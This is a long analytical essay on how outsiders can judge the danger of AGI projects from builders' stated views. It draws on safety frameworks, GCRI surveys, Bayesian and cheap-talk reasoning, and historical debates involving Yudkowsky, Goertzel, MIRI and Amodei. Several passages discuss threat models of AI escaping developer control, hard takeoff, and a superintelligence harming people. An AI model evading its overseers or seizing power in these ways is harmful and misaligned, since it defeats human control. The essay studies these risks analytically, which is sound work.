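# Judging the danger of an AI project from its builder's stated views

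## What outsiders are trying to judge

Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) publish a lot about its dangers. They estimate risks, describe what they hope to build and how they plan to control it, and promise to hold back if they cannot. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that twelve of these companies published or updated a safety framework in 2025. A safety framework is a policy on which abilities in a model will trigger which precautions.

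Nearly everyone who reads these documents is an outsider who has to judge a company without access to its systems, staff or internal records. This includes legislators and most investors, journalists and customers. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit*, for instance, says that powerful systems must stay safe, aligned with what humans intend and under human control. An outsider can agree with this and still not know whether OpenAI's next system will fit the description. Outsiders have to decide how much such a statement should change their estimate of the probability that the project will end in harm.

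A builder is a researcher, team or company trying to make artificial general intelligence (AGI) or the most capable AI systems of the day. Bengio and colleagues use a broader term, "AI developer", for any organisation that designs, builds or adapts AI, which would include a bank that adapts someone else's chatbot for its website.

AGI means AI able to do most of the intellectual work that people do, though exact definitions vary. OpenAI's April 2018 Charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Bengio and colleagues require a system that equals or beats people on all or almost all cognitive tasks. A system could meet OpenAI's definition and still fail at many tasks nobody pays for. The definition has also mattered commercially. The programmer Simon Willison points out that OpenAI planned to license its "pre-AGI" technologies to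 Microsoft, so the agreement depended on somebody being able to tell when AGI had arrived.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers intend and remain correctable by humans. Bengio and colleagues use the word more loosely, for a system's tendency to act in line with human intentions, values or norms, where the humans may be developers, users, a particular community or society as a whole. A system perfectly aligned with its developer is only as harmless as the developer's intentions, so a company's claim that its model is aligned is incomplete unless it says with whom.

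Architecture here means the parts of an AI system, how they connect, and what the builder trains or designs the system to pursue. Engineers often use the word more narrowly, for the layout of the neural network at the core (as in "transformer architecture", the layout behind most current general-purpose models). The wider meaning is useful because two systems built around the same network can differ greatly in danger, for example if one answers questions in a chat window and the other has tools, a bank account and a standing instruction to earn money.

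### Four kinds of statement

A builder's stated views are what it says, in public or in interviews, about risk, goals, plans and promises. Separating these helps because an outsider can check some much better than others.

Risk estimates concern how likely harm is and how bad it would be. Some are numbers, but many are only expressions of worry. OpenAI wrote in its Charter that it was concerned about late-stage AGI development becoming a race without time for adequate precautions. Outsiders can't measure whether that degree of concern was right, but they can examine the reasoning behind an estimate and watch whether the builder acts as if it believes the estimate.

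Goals are what the builder is trying to bring about. OpenAI's stated mission is that AGI should benefit all of humanity, and it wrote in its Charter that it would consider the mission fulfilled if its work helped someone else achieve this. Its later aims are more concrete. TechRadar's *Entirely automating everything is not the future we want* reports that the company wants to build an automated AI researcher, speed up the economy and give everyone on Earth a personal AGI. Such aims help outsiders guess what the builder will attempt, but they help much less in judging whether the project will cause harm, since hardly anyone announces a harmful goal.

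Technical plans describe how the builder means to make the system work and keep it safe. In *Above-Average AI Scientists* (2008), the early AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky complained that nearly everyone in the AGI field was rushing to write code when they should have been looking for a theory precise enough to permit stable self-improvement, in which a system rewrites itself without losing its original purpose. Both approaches are technical plans, and a specialist can assess such a plan on its merits without trusting its author, provided the author has published enough of it.

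Promises commit the builder to future conduct. In its Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. An outsider can check a promise by waiting, but only if its terms are clear enough to tell whether the builder has broken it. OpenAI did not say who would decide whether a rival was value-aligned, and it left the specifics to case-by-case agreements.

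A company's stated views also come from many people and can change. OpenAI said it had refined the Charter over two years, with feedback from many people inside and outside the organisation, so it may not match the private opinion of any one of them. In April 2026 the company issued new principles. Euronews' *OpenAI just changed its principals. Here's what's changing* (2026) reports that OpenAI now expects to work with governments, international agencies and other AGI projects to "sufficiently solve serious alignment, safety or societal problems before proceeding further". That is an expectation about joint work, whereas the 2018 clause was a commitment about what OpenAI itself would do, so anyone who relies on a builder's stated views needs to know when they were stated.

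### What speakers mean by "safety" and "catastrophe"

A builder's statement about safety may be true as the builder means it and false as an outsider understands it. Bengio and colleagues call an AI system safe if it is unlikely to cause harm, whether through malicious misuse or malfunction. The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, find that people in the field often use a narrower conception. The broad conception covers all research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, including work on bias, misinformation and privacy, while the narrow one is mainly or only about catastrophes from future systems. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue for the broad conception, partly because they expect it to reduce more harm than an arbitrary boundary would. If a company reports that two hundred employees work on safety, outsiders can't tell from the headcount whether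 most of them filter hateful output or study how a system could escape control.

Engineers use "safe" in further senses. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), from a meeting held on behalf of the US National Science Foundation, finds no single concise definition of safety and sorts the definitions that participants discussed into three groups. The first concerns the state of the system, such as a requirement that a small drone never hit the ceiling. The second concerns resistance to adversaries. The third concerns the people who deal with the system, who may perceive it as unsafe even when it passes every other test.

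"Catastrophe" covers an even wider range. California enacted a law on the largest AI models in September 2025, SB 53, and AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces its text. A "catastrophic risk" there is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of a few listed things:

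- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

Legislators chose the figure of 50, and analysts at the California State Assembly described an earlier draft that had 100. Some of the researchers whom Harding and Kirk-Giannini quote have in mind the end of the human species, or its permanent loss of power. The world's population of eight billion is 160 million times 50.

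Experts disagree about what kind of event counts as a catastrophe, as well as how large it must be. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk from AI. One respondent named the belief that AI will eventually destroy humans, and another named the belief that catastrophe is impossible. A third objected to the idea that the risk comes from rogue AI, and pointed to slow harms that accumulate, such as rising inequality or fake news undermining a shared view of the world. These slow harms don't arise from a single incident, so they fall outside the Californian definition. A company could therefore truthfully report a low catastrophic risk under SB 53 while that respondent thought a catastrophe was well under way.

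### The two parts of a project's danger

Bengio and colleagues define risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of a harm. Suppose one fixes the severity, at whatever level of harm one cares about. The probability that a given project causes that harm, through a powerful system of its own, is then a product of two factors:

danger = P(powerful system) × P(harm, given a powerful system)

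The first factor is the chance that the project produces a powerful system. The second is the chance that such a system, if built, does the harm. The numbers below are invented to illustrate how the factors combine.

| Project | Chance of a powerful system | Chance of harm, given such a system | Danger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dismissive amateur | 0.0001 | 0.5 | 0.00005 |
| Careful leading company | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
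| Careless leading company | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 |

The amateur dismisses the risk, and a powerful system would be ten times as likely to do harm in the amateur's hands as in the careful company's. Yet the company is 300 times as dangerous, because it is 3,000 times as likely to succeed in building one. To be no more dangerous than the amateur, the company would have to cut its chance of harm given success from 1 in 20 to 1 in 6,000. Even if the amateur's success were certain to cause harm, the amateur's danger would be only 0.0001.

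So a more careful project is not necessarily less dangerous. Care does matter between projects of equal ability, and in the last two rows of the table carelessness multiplies the danger by ten. But care can also raise a project's chance of success. Imagine a company with a 0.1 chance of success and a 0.1 chance of harm given success, for a danger of 0.01. It becomes more careful, and its good reputation attracts talented staff and investors until its numbers match those of the careful company in the table. Its chance of harm given success has halved to 0.05, but its chance of success has tripled to 0.3, so its danger has risen to 0.015.

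Most of what builders say about their attitudes bears on the second factor, which depends on at least four things: whether the builder is sincere, how well it understands the danger, how much work it puts into safeguards, and whether it can keep to its plan under pressure, such as when a rival is about to release something better or money is running out. Stated views can be evidence on each of these, but a sincere builder can still fail on the other three. If its theory of the danger is mistaken, for example, it will put its safeguards in the wrong place. California's SB 53 prohibits a company that has trained one of the largest models from making materially false or misleading statements about its catastrophic risk, but exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. An honest and reasonable mistake about the danger therefore doesn't break this rule, though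 it leaves the system just as dangerous.

Commenters on Yudkowsky's essay *Above Average AI Scientists* had an argument of this kind about Yudkowsky himself. One called him dangerous because he thought he was smart enough to make a safe AI. Another replied that he would not build an AI until he had a formal proof that it was safe, which was no guarantee but fairly comforting. The response was that he was more likely to convince himself he had such a proof than to produce one. They disagreed about his understanding, and about whether his plan would protect anyone if that understanding was faulty, but nobody in the exchange accused him of insincerity.

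### From lone researchers to large companies

Between about 2000 and 2013, the people who declared AGI as their goal were mostly lone researchers and small teams. At one of this tiny subfield's conferences, Yudkowsky met the head of a funded AGI project inside a major corporation, and he came away convinced that people did not have to pass any test to start such a project. He judged the typical attendee to be an above-average scientist, but well short of the leading names in mainstream AI. The mailing lists also attracted ordinary programmers who wanted to build a really big semantic net (a diagram of concepts joined by labelled links). In his view these people were not dangerous as individuals, and he did not panic when another project announced that it would achieve general intelligence within five years. This was one man's impression of his colleagues, and some commenters did not trust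 his ability to rank them, but none of those projects produced AGI. The first factor in the product above was so close to zero that a builder's attitude to risk made almost no difference to how dangerous the project was.

Yudkowsky warned against extrapolating from the researchers of 2008. He thought a breakthrough might repopulate the field with people of the calibre of Peter Norvig, a research director at Google. One commenter suspected that AGI would come from small, continuous improvements to services such as Google's search engine. Another replied that Google seemed to be making a show of not trying.

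By late 2026, the builders with a serious chance of success are a few large companies and some well-funded start-ups. Small projects did not vanish, and GCRI's *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* still found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries. The thresholds in SB 53 give an idea of the leading builders' scale. A "frontier developer" is one that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it is "large" if it and its affiliates took in more than $500 million in the previous year. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* describes the targets as "the OpenAIs, Anthropics, and Googles of the AI industry". A start-up with enough investor money can cross the computing threshold with hardly any revenue. It then doesn't have to publish a safety framework, but the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic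 risk still applies.

For builders like these, the first factor is no longer negligible, and the second is now worth a lot of effort to estimate, though it has also become harder to estimate from conversation. Yudkowsky could form an opinion of a project by sitting next to its leader at lunch, but a large company has executives, researchers, investors and lawyers who may disagree with one another and may leave.

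People who have thought about this problem disagree about which of four things to judge. Some consider a builder's stated concern the best evidence available, because someone who does not see a danger is unlikely to guard against it. Sceptics about talk would look at the builder's incentives, and at actions that require more sacrifice than a careless or insincere builder would accept. A more technical school would judge the system's design, because a machine does what its architecture leads it to do, whatever its makers hoped. Others would judge the whole group of builders, since they compete with and learn from one another, and one builder's restraint may only change who builds the system first.

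## The case for judging builders by their stated views

Precautions cost money and slow a project down, so a builder who thinks a danger is imaginary has no reason to take them. This is the main reason to listen to what builders say. On this argument, builders must believe in a danger to guard against it, though some who believe in it may still take no precautions.

There are exceptions, because a precaution can serve more than one purpose. A company that locks up its model so that rivals can't copy it also makes the model harder for terrorists to get, whether or not it has ever thought about them. But this only helps with dangers that are reduced by precautions the builder already has some other reason to take.

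### A project concerned from the ground up

Yudkowsky stated a demanding version of the view on 27 October 2013, in a debate about the strategy of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit where he worked. He and MIRI's director, Luke Muehlhauser, met with three people who had doubts about the strategy: Holden Karnofsky, co-head of the charity evaluator GiveWell; Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science at Stanford; and Dario Amodei, then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics and later a co-founder and the chief executive of Anthropic. MIRI (2014) summarizes their disagreements. The arguments themselves are in the 62-page transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, which MIRI edited and paraphrased, so the wording isn't always what people said.

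Karnofsky asked whom MIRI's research was for. Yudkowsky answered that he had never had much hope of going to a random AGI project thirty years later, just before it destroyed the world, and giving it results that would make its system safe. He said the results could be used only by a project that had worked "from the ground up" with what he considered a reasonable level of concern, which was "way, way beyond" anything he saw in AI projects at the time. He knew of no way to take a powerful system made of arbitrary parts and make it safe.

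Muehlhauser compared this to autopilot software. Engineers who need guarantees about how a system will behave choose a different architecture from engineers who just want to solve the problem with little effort. He thought the easiest route to AGI was probably "some massive kluge" of machine learning and narrower programs, which nobody thinking about safety from the beginning would choose.

If this is right, early statements are valuable evidence, because a builder that dismisses the danger at the start will have made the important choices by the time it changes its mind.

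The visitors doubted this for several reasons. Steinhardt said that the more technical safety research people have done, the later in a project they can add the results. Building safety in from the start needs the least research but much more outreach, because somebody has to win the builders over first.

Amodei's objection began with image classifiers. Engineers weren't designing them with safety in mind and couldn't see in detail how they worked, yet he doubted that an AI containing one would necessarily be dangerous. He asked at what level of a system its overall goals begin to matter. Yudkowsky partly agreed, saying he was "basically happy" to put a well-understood learning algorithm for vision into a safe system. He worried about the parts that set policy and modify the system itself, where one error could permanently distort its purpose. So even on Yudkowsky's account, an outsider should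 care most about the views of whoever decides the overall plan, and much less about those of a team that supplies a component.

Karnofsky thought researchers would be better able to solve many of the hard problems later, when they had more advanced AI to experiment on and to help them. He also expected a good deal of seriousness and cooperation once people recognised a technology as dangerous. Yudkowsky thought it was hard to get people to act. He gave the example of the physicist Leo Szilard, who needed first a reluctant Enrico Fermi and then Albert Einstein to get the US president to pay attention to nuclear chain reactions. If Karnofsky was right, a builder's indifference in 2013 was weak evidence of how it would behave when its system became powerful.

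The group also argued about whether an indifferent builder might make a safe system anyway. Amodei suggested that many potentially world-ending AIs would first fail in ways that crippled them, so that working and being safe would tend to go together. Yudkowsky replied that a system can work without being safe, even though it has to work to be safe. Steinhardt thought builders would have plenty of incentive to solve one central problem, how a system should learn what people want, before AI became superhuman. When Yudkowsky asked who was working on it, Steinhardt didn't know of anyone, though he described programs that infer a driver's preferences from the driving.

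Yudkowsky thought that unconcerned builders, by default, look for something that works, only then try to see inside it, and if that proves hard, give up and use it anyway. For a book chapter on machine ethics, he had once imagined a bank whose software rejects people with typically black names. Its designers had barred it from using race, but it had found something that correlates with race. He thought the example was far-fetched when he wrote it. He later said that something like it had happened, though he was hazy about the details, and he blamed designers who had not made it a priority to see how the software decided.

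Steinhardt didn't accept the general picture, because engineers have to understand a program to some degree to debug it. Amodei called the difficulty of making an AI transparent the linchpin of the debate. That difficulty determines how much a builder's attitude counts. Even indifferent builders will look inside an AI if doing so is easy and useful, but only a worried builder will make the effort if it is hard and commercially pointless.

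### Companies that give concern as their reason for existing

If the builder's concern matters, concerned people have a reason to become builders. Several companies have justified building AI this way. OpenAI wrote in its 2018 Charter that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. The company wrote in 2023 that they did so because AI might change the world as much as the industrial revolution did, "but we aren't confident it will go well". It also argued that much safety research requires access to the most capable models. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever started with two others in 2024, announced that its only product would be a safe superintelligence. It planned to advance capabilities "as fast as possible while making sure our safety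 always remains ahead", and said its business model would insulate this work from short-term commercial pressure.

The shared argument is that powerful AI is probably coming no matter who builds it, that the outcome depends partly on how much the builder cares about the danger, and that a builder has to be among the leading developers to have any influence. This gives an outsider a reason to prefer a concerned company to an unconcerned one of equal ability, but it doesn't show that adding another capable company makes the world safer, however careful that company is.

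These companies also come closer than most to meeting Yudkowsky's requirement of concern from the ground up, because they professed concern from their earliest days. But he meant concern in how a project does its work, and a founding statement explains why a company exists. A founder who mainly wanted to build AGI, and to hire people who worry about it, would have good reason to write the same statement. To distinguish such founders from those motivated mainly by concern, outsiders therefore look at signals that are hard to fake and at what the companies went on to do.

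### How far a statement should move an estimate

Bayes' rule is the standard way to work out how much a piece of evidence should change a probability. It needs three numbers here, and the ones below are invented. Suppose that 30% of builders are careful, in the sense that they will take effective precautions. Suppose that 95% of the careful ones publicly voice concern about the danger, and that 60% of the careless ones do so as well. Everyone else dismisses the danger. Among 1,000 builders, this gives:

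| | Voice concern | Dismiss the danger | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Careful | 285 | 15 | 300 |
| Careless | 420 | 280 | 700 |
| All builders | 705 | 295 | 1,000 |

An outsider who hears a builder voice concern is dealing with one of the 705, of whom 285 are careful:

P(careful | concern) = (0.30 × 0.95) / (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.60) = 0.285 / 0.705 ≈ 40%

An outsider who hears a dismissal is dealing with one of the 295, of whom only 15 are careful:

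P(careful | dismissal) = 0.015 / 0.295 ≈ 5%

So concern raises the probability that the builder is careful from 30% to 40%, while dismissal lowers it to 5%. Concern shifts the probability less because both kinds of builder often voice it. A careful builder is only about 1.6 times as likely as a careless one to express concern, whereas a careless builder is eight times as likely as a careful one to dismiss the danger. Careless builders have reasons to sound worried, such as recruiting staff or reassuring regulators, and careful builders gain much less by pretending to be reckless.

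A builder's statement has a smaller effect on the estimate of the danger itself. Suppose, as in the earlier invented figures for the leading companies, that a powerful system has a 5% chance of doing harm if its builder is careful and a 50% chance if its builder is careless. Before the builder says anything, an outsider should estimate a 36.5% chance of harm if the project succeeds. That estimate falls to about 32% after a statement of concern and rises to about 48% after a dismissal. An outsider who stops worrying because a chief executive sounds worried has therefore badly misjudged the evidence, though there is more reason to become alarmed when a chief executive dismisses the whole subject.

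The result depends on how often careless builders voice concern, which nobody has measured. Measuring it would require records of both what a set of builders said and how careful they actually were.

### What AGI projects said in 2017 and 2020

Builders' statements are at least on record. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a think tank, has twice tried to list every active AGI project, along with what its builders have said about it. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) found 45 projects. GCRI's 2020 survey found 72, but most of the increase came from better search methods, which also showed that 70 projects had been active in 2017. Of those 70, 57 were still active.

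Both surveys recorded seven attributes of each project: its type of institution, whether it published its code, any military connections, its country or countries, its goals for its AGI, its engagement with safety, and its size. The 2020 survey sorted stated goals into humanitarian, intellectual (advancing knowledge), profit, transhumanist, animal welfare and ecocentric, and used a separate label when the researchers couldn't identify a project's goals. Its overview counted a project as engaged on safety if the project actively tried to make its AGI safe or said that it supported other people's safety work. It counted all other projects as not engaged, whether they openly dismissed safety concerns or had published nothing about them.

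That last choice matters when applying the calculation above, because silence is weaker evidence than dismissal, especially from a three-person project with a bare website.

A project's stated goals tended to go with its type of institution and its engagement on safety. Baum found that academic projects mostly stated the goal of advancing knowledge, while corporate projects mostly stated the goal of benefiting humanity and were more likely to be active on safety. In 2020, GCRI again found a cluster of corporate projects with humanitarian goals and some engagement on safety, and a cluster of academic projects with intellectual goals and no engagement on safety. Many of the academic projects had funding from military research agencies, such as DARPA in the United States. Another cluster was mostly small companies that were not engaged on safety. Of all 72 projects, more than half stated humanitarian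 goals, and most were not active on safety.

The stated goals don't establish that companies are kinder than universities, and the researchers warned against reading them so literally. Many projects planned to sell AGI as a product but few gave profit as a goal, and GCRI pointed out that companies that don't mention profit may well be seeking it. GCRI also found many projects that said they were focused on AGI but showed no other sign of working on it, so even their claim to be builders was doubtful. It counted these projects separately from the 72.

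Another reason humanitarian goals are weak evidence is that stating one commits a builder to very little. Several of the small companies new to the 2020 survey wanted to help humanity and bring an AGI to market, and the cluster of unengaged small companies shows that commercial ambition often came without visible safety work. A builder that makes a statement about safety at least names a problem it would have to address.

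This picture is historical, since the researchers collected their data between June and September 2020. They used published material, mostly in English. The four largest projects they found were DeepMind, OpenAI and two brain-research projects in Lausanne, Switzerland. Few people would now list a Swiss brain-simulation project among those most likely to produce AGI.

The change since then has made statements of concern less informative. Suppose that, in a field where most projects say nothing about safety, 60% of careful builders and 20% of careless ones express concern. Hearing a builder express concern would then raise the probability that the builder is careful from 30% to 56%. In 2026, nearly all the leading companies publish something about the danger, and California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework whether they are careful or not. If 95% of careful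 builders and 90% of careless ones express concern, hearing it raises the probability only from 30% to 31%. These figures are invented too, but whatever the exact numbers, an outsider learns less from expressions of concern as they become more normal.

### The dispute between Ben Goertzel and the Singularity Institute

Ben Goertzel is a good test case because he was open about his views and nobody seriously doubted that he meant well. He founded the AGI conference series and led OpenCog, an attempt to build AGI as open-source software. He also knew the people who feared that his work would kill everyone. The Singularity Institute, renamed MIRI in 2013, helped fund OpenCog in 2008 and gave him the title of director of research, although OpenCog was the only research he directed.

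In 2010 supporters of the Singularity Institute filled the comments on Ben Goertzel's blog with hopes that his OpenCog project would fail. Goertzel (2010) answered them in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*. He objected to the idea that anyone who moves towards advanced AGI without a design for "provably non-dangerous AGI" will very probably bring about the end of humanity. The institute called such a safe design Friendly AI.

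He complained that he had never seen a clear argument for this, so he put one together himself. IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, carries the full post, with the premises he attributed to the institute and his reasons for doubting them. In a "hard takeoff", an AGI repeatedly improves itself and becomes enormously more intelligent.

| Premise, as Goertzel states it | His answer |
| --- | --- |
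| A mind picked at random from all possible minds would be very unlikely to be friendly to humans. | Reasonably plausible, though high intelligence might bring a sense of connection with other beings. He wasn't sure either way. |
| Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values would probably drift into having little respect for them. | Doubtful. Human values have changed over time and already take many forms, so they are probably fairly robust. |
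| Once AGI reaches a certain level, a hard takeoff is fairly likely, and people would have little hope of stopping it. | Possible, but very unlikely before an AGI has obviously matched a highly intelligent human, and progress to that point would be somewhat gradual. |
| A hard takeoff that doesn't start from a provably Friendly design will very probably produce a system with no respect for humans' right to exist. | Unknown. It depends on features of the AGI that researchers will identify by experimenting with early systems. |

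Goertzel agreed that the conclusion follows if one accepts all of this, and that AGI could, in the worst case, wipe out humanity. He worried more about malicious people using early AGI for destruction than about a hard takeoff, and he thought advanced AGI might protect people from other technologies and cure their diseases. In his view, giving up on it because of a speculative danger would also lead to deaths.

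He also doubted that anyone could supply the proof the institute wanted. A proof about a physical machine rests on current physics, which scientists may revise. Nobody knew how to turn the everyday idea of safety into a precise mathematical goal. He suspected that any highly intelligent system running on realistic computing power would have to be somewhat unpredictable. He had sketched a design, GOLEM, that might keep its goals while rewriting itself, but it needed far too much computation to be practical.

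Goertzel proposed building early systems such as artificial toddlers and robot butlers, studying their ethics and intelligence, and developing a theory from the results. Humanity could then decide whether to go on, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to guard against dangerous technologies. This plan only works if the early systems show their faults while people can still correct them. Goertzel recognized this, and said that anyone who accepted the institute's idea would expect one of the toddlers to take off and destroy everybody, but he didn't think that was likely.

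Goertzel's reply on random minds was stronger. In Muehlhauser and Goertzel's *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012), he recalled a class in which Anna Salamon of the institute said that a superhuman AGI without an explicit theory of Friendliness was almost sure to destroy humanity. She argued that a mind drawn at random would have almost no chance of being friendly. He objected that nobody was proposing to build a random mind. He wanted to give an AGI benevolent goals and a roughly human-like architecture, and then raise it with care. By his account, she then replied that the risk was still not zero, and with so much at stake it was better to be safe. That may be a good reason for caution, but it is a much weaker claim than "almost sure", and he was right to distinguish the two.

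When readers of the forum Less Wrong discussed Goertzel's post, one argued that intelligence beyond a certain point requires empathy, because a mind without it would miss the endless benefits of cooperation. The institute's defenders replied that a superintelligence wouldn't need human partners if it could take people apart and build better partners from their atoms. This reply undermines the hope that intelligence alone will make an AGI kind, but it is a much weaker objection to Goertzel's plan, which relied on upbringing and experiment.

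Muehlhauser, who by then ran the institute, conceded the main complaint, writing that the idea was commonly held there but that nobody had published a clear, formal argument for it, at least not to his satisfaction. He intended to write up arguments for whatever he still believed after working through them. Goertzel said that if someone gave him a rational argument that his work would probably destroy humanity, he would stop and do something else. But Goertzel himself would decide whether an argument was good enough, and he added that he would probably follow his own intuition over somebody else's.

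### When the builder disagrees with the assessor

Goertzel does not belong among the dismissers, to whom the Bayes calculation gives a 5% chance of being careful. He had thought about the danger, accepted that the worst case was extinction, and set out what he would do about it. He rejected a particular theory of how likely the catastrophe was and what could prevent it. There is no reason to expect the same proportion of careless builders among people like him as among those who laugh the subject off.

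Goertzel's disagreement could still be evidence of danger, but how much depends on whether the institute's theory was true. Suppose an outsider thinks a system built on Goertzel's plan would have a 90% chance of doing catastrophic harm if the theory was right, and a 10% chance if it was wrong. An outsider who gives the theory a 20% chance of being right should put the overall probability of harm at 26%, and one who gives it an 80% chance should put it at 74%. Goertzel is equally sincere and willing to listen in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the outsider's confidence in a theory for which, as its own supporters admitted, nobody had yet published a satisfactory argument.

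Steinhardt raised the same problem with Yudkowsky in 2013. According to Open Philanthropy's transcript, he said Yudkowsky seemed to judge people's ability in the field by how far they agreed with things Yudkowsky considered obvious and settled. Yudkowsky said he could see how it looked that way from the outside, but that people invented schemes for safe AI and then never asked how the schemes could fail, as any computer security expert would. Karnofsky thought this only showed that they weren't taking the subject seriously yet. Amodei found the reasoning circular, because Yudkowsky's evidence that others lacked the skill came entirely from Friendly AI, and whether people ought to think about AI in his way was part of the dispute.

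The conversation also showed how easily an assessor can misread a stated view. Karnofsky had written about an AI that would work like Google Maps, suggesting plans and leaving people to decide whether to follow them. Yudkowsky used this as an example of an uncritical proposal for building safe AI. Karnofsky said he had taken pains to explain that it wasn't a proposal, only a possibility that MIRI should consider. Yudkowsky answered that he found such disclaimers "fundamentally unconvincing". Steinhardt observed that several times that day somebody had quoted a remark that sounded ridiculous, but seemed less so when they looked it up. An outsider working from a headline or an interview clip should be careful, since this could happen even among five people in one room.

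An outsider can still consider the quality of a builder's reasoning. Some readers of the dialogue between Muehlhauser and Goertzel trusted Goertzel less afterward, and not simply because he had disagreed with them. He had called the goal of turning every molecule into a Mickey Mouse shape stupid and out of harmony with the cosmos, but couldn't say precisely what he meant. He also strongly suspected that psychic phenomena were real. That suspicion is much less relevant to the danger of his project than his vagueness about stupid goals, because a builder who relies on an intuition that superintelligent systems will drift away from such goals may leave out a needed safeguard.

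Amodei would have done badly on a test of agreement with Yudkowsky. According to MIRI's summary, he and Steinhardt find it implausible that an AI meant to make people happy would cover the universe with smiling faces. Yudkowsky considered that failure typical of what could go wrong. Eight years later, Amodei helped found a company on the argument that AI is dangerous. An assessor who had treated his doubts as indifference to the danger would have misjudged what he cared about.

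A more useful question is whether a builder can state the case for the danger in a form its proponents would recognise, give reasons for rejecting parts of it, and say what would change their mind. Goertzel did well on the first two. On the third, he offered to stop if someone gave him a rational argument, and he listed a pause among humanity's options after studying early systems, but he didn't say what finding from those systems would be alarming enough to justify one.

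## The case for judging incentives and costly actions instead

Goertzel's critics could assume he meant what he said, but outsiders have to question whether a large company does, because it gains or loses by what its listeners believe. People who distrust company statements therefore consider what the company gains by making them, and put more trust in actions that a careless company would find too expensive.

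### When words alone carry information

Economists use the term cheap talk for a statement that is as easy to make when it is false as when it is true. Cheap talk can still convey information. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) analyzed how much it can convey when the speaker knows something the listener doesn't and the listener then makes a decision that affects them both. If they want somewhat different things, the speaker reports only which of several ranges the truth lies in. Under some further assumptions, the listener does better as their preferences become more similar.

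For example, suppose a builder knows how safe its system is on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely, and wants outsiders to think the system is 0.05 safer than it is. If they believed exact figures, a builder at 0.60 would report 0.65. They would learn to subtract 0.05, the builder would start reporting 0.70, and exact figures would soon mean nothing. Ranges can survive this. The most informative set possible has three:

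| Message | True safety | Outsiders' best estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 0 to 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Middle | 0.13 to 0.47 | 0.30 |
| High | 0.47 to 1 | 0.73 |

A builder whose safety is 0.40 wants outsiders to believe it is 0.45. Saying "high" would make them believe 0.73, which is 0.28 too high, while "middle" would leave their belief only 0.15 too low, so the builder truthfully says "middle". The ranges get wider towards the top, so the most reassuring message is the vaguest. If the builder wanted to seem safer by 0.25 or more, no message would be informative.

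A builder's claim about safety is informative only if the builder has something to lose from too much trust. It might, for instance, if customers gave the system work it couldn't do safely and then sued. A builder that just wants to look as safe as possible will always claim that its system's safety is high. The MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes *Cheap Talk* cover the two extremes: a speaker who shares the listener's interests can reveal everything, and one whose interests are directly opposed can reveal nothing useful.

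No builder wants a catastrophe, but a company keeps much of the profit from an early release while other people bear much of the risk. Its statements are therefore more credible about faults that would hurt the company itself, such as a model leaking its trade secrets, than about faults that would mainly hurt other people.

Few real statements are pure cheap talk, either. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a continuum with cheap talk at one end and verifiable disclosure, where a speaker can withhold information but can't lie, at the other. A chief executive's prediction in an interview is near the cheap-talk end, and a test result that an outside laboratory can repeat is near the disclosure end. California's SB 53 moves the largest developers' statements about catastrophic risk some way toward disclosure, because it forbids materially false ones.

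### What each audience rewards

A company talks about safety to several audiences at once, including potential recruits. Researchers who worry about AI prefer to work for people who share their concern, so a company that voices it can recruit some researchers who would turn down a rival that dismissed the risks.

Investors want growth, so a company that might give up sales appeals to them less. Before Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, it had to file a registration statement, which describes a company's business and risks to prospective investors. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) thought the company had played down both the danger and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. In his view, it wanted to claim a big mission while sounding as much like a normal company as possible.

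A company benefits from seeming responsible and competent, because regulators then have less reason to impose rules on it. Warnings can bring new rules, but a large company may not mind rules that its smaller rivals can't afford to follow.

The public rewards a company it trusts. Kim, writing on a personal website, relays a Guardian report that Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, became the top free app in Apple's US store after the company's dispute with the Pentagon over military use. This account is second-hand, and publicity alone might have caused the rise, but the rise fits the idea that refusing something on principle can attract customers.

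A statement is more informative if it displeases its audience. On 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei promised to pace the training and release of AI systems, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that they were safe. He added that the company would not bend to business or political pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Shareholders don't usually want to hear this, but Anthropic had priced the offering the evening before, so the promise came too late to deter the investors who bought shares in it. The company itself will also decide how long is necessary.

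By Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic had told prospective investors in a filing three weeks earlier that it would slow the frontier of AI only together with the rest of the industry. A company can hold back an unsafe model and refuse to slow down in general without contradicting itself. Still, people who read only the filing and people who heard only the speech would expect different conduct from Anthropic.

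### Do warnings advertise the product?

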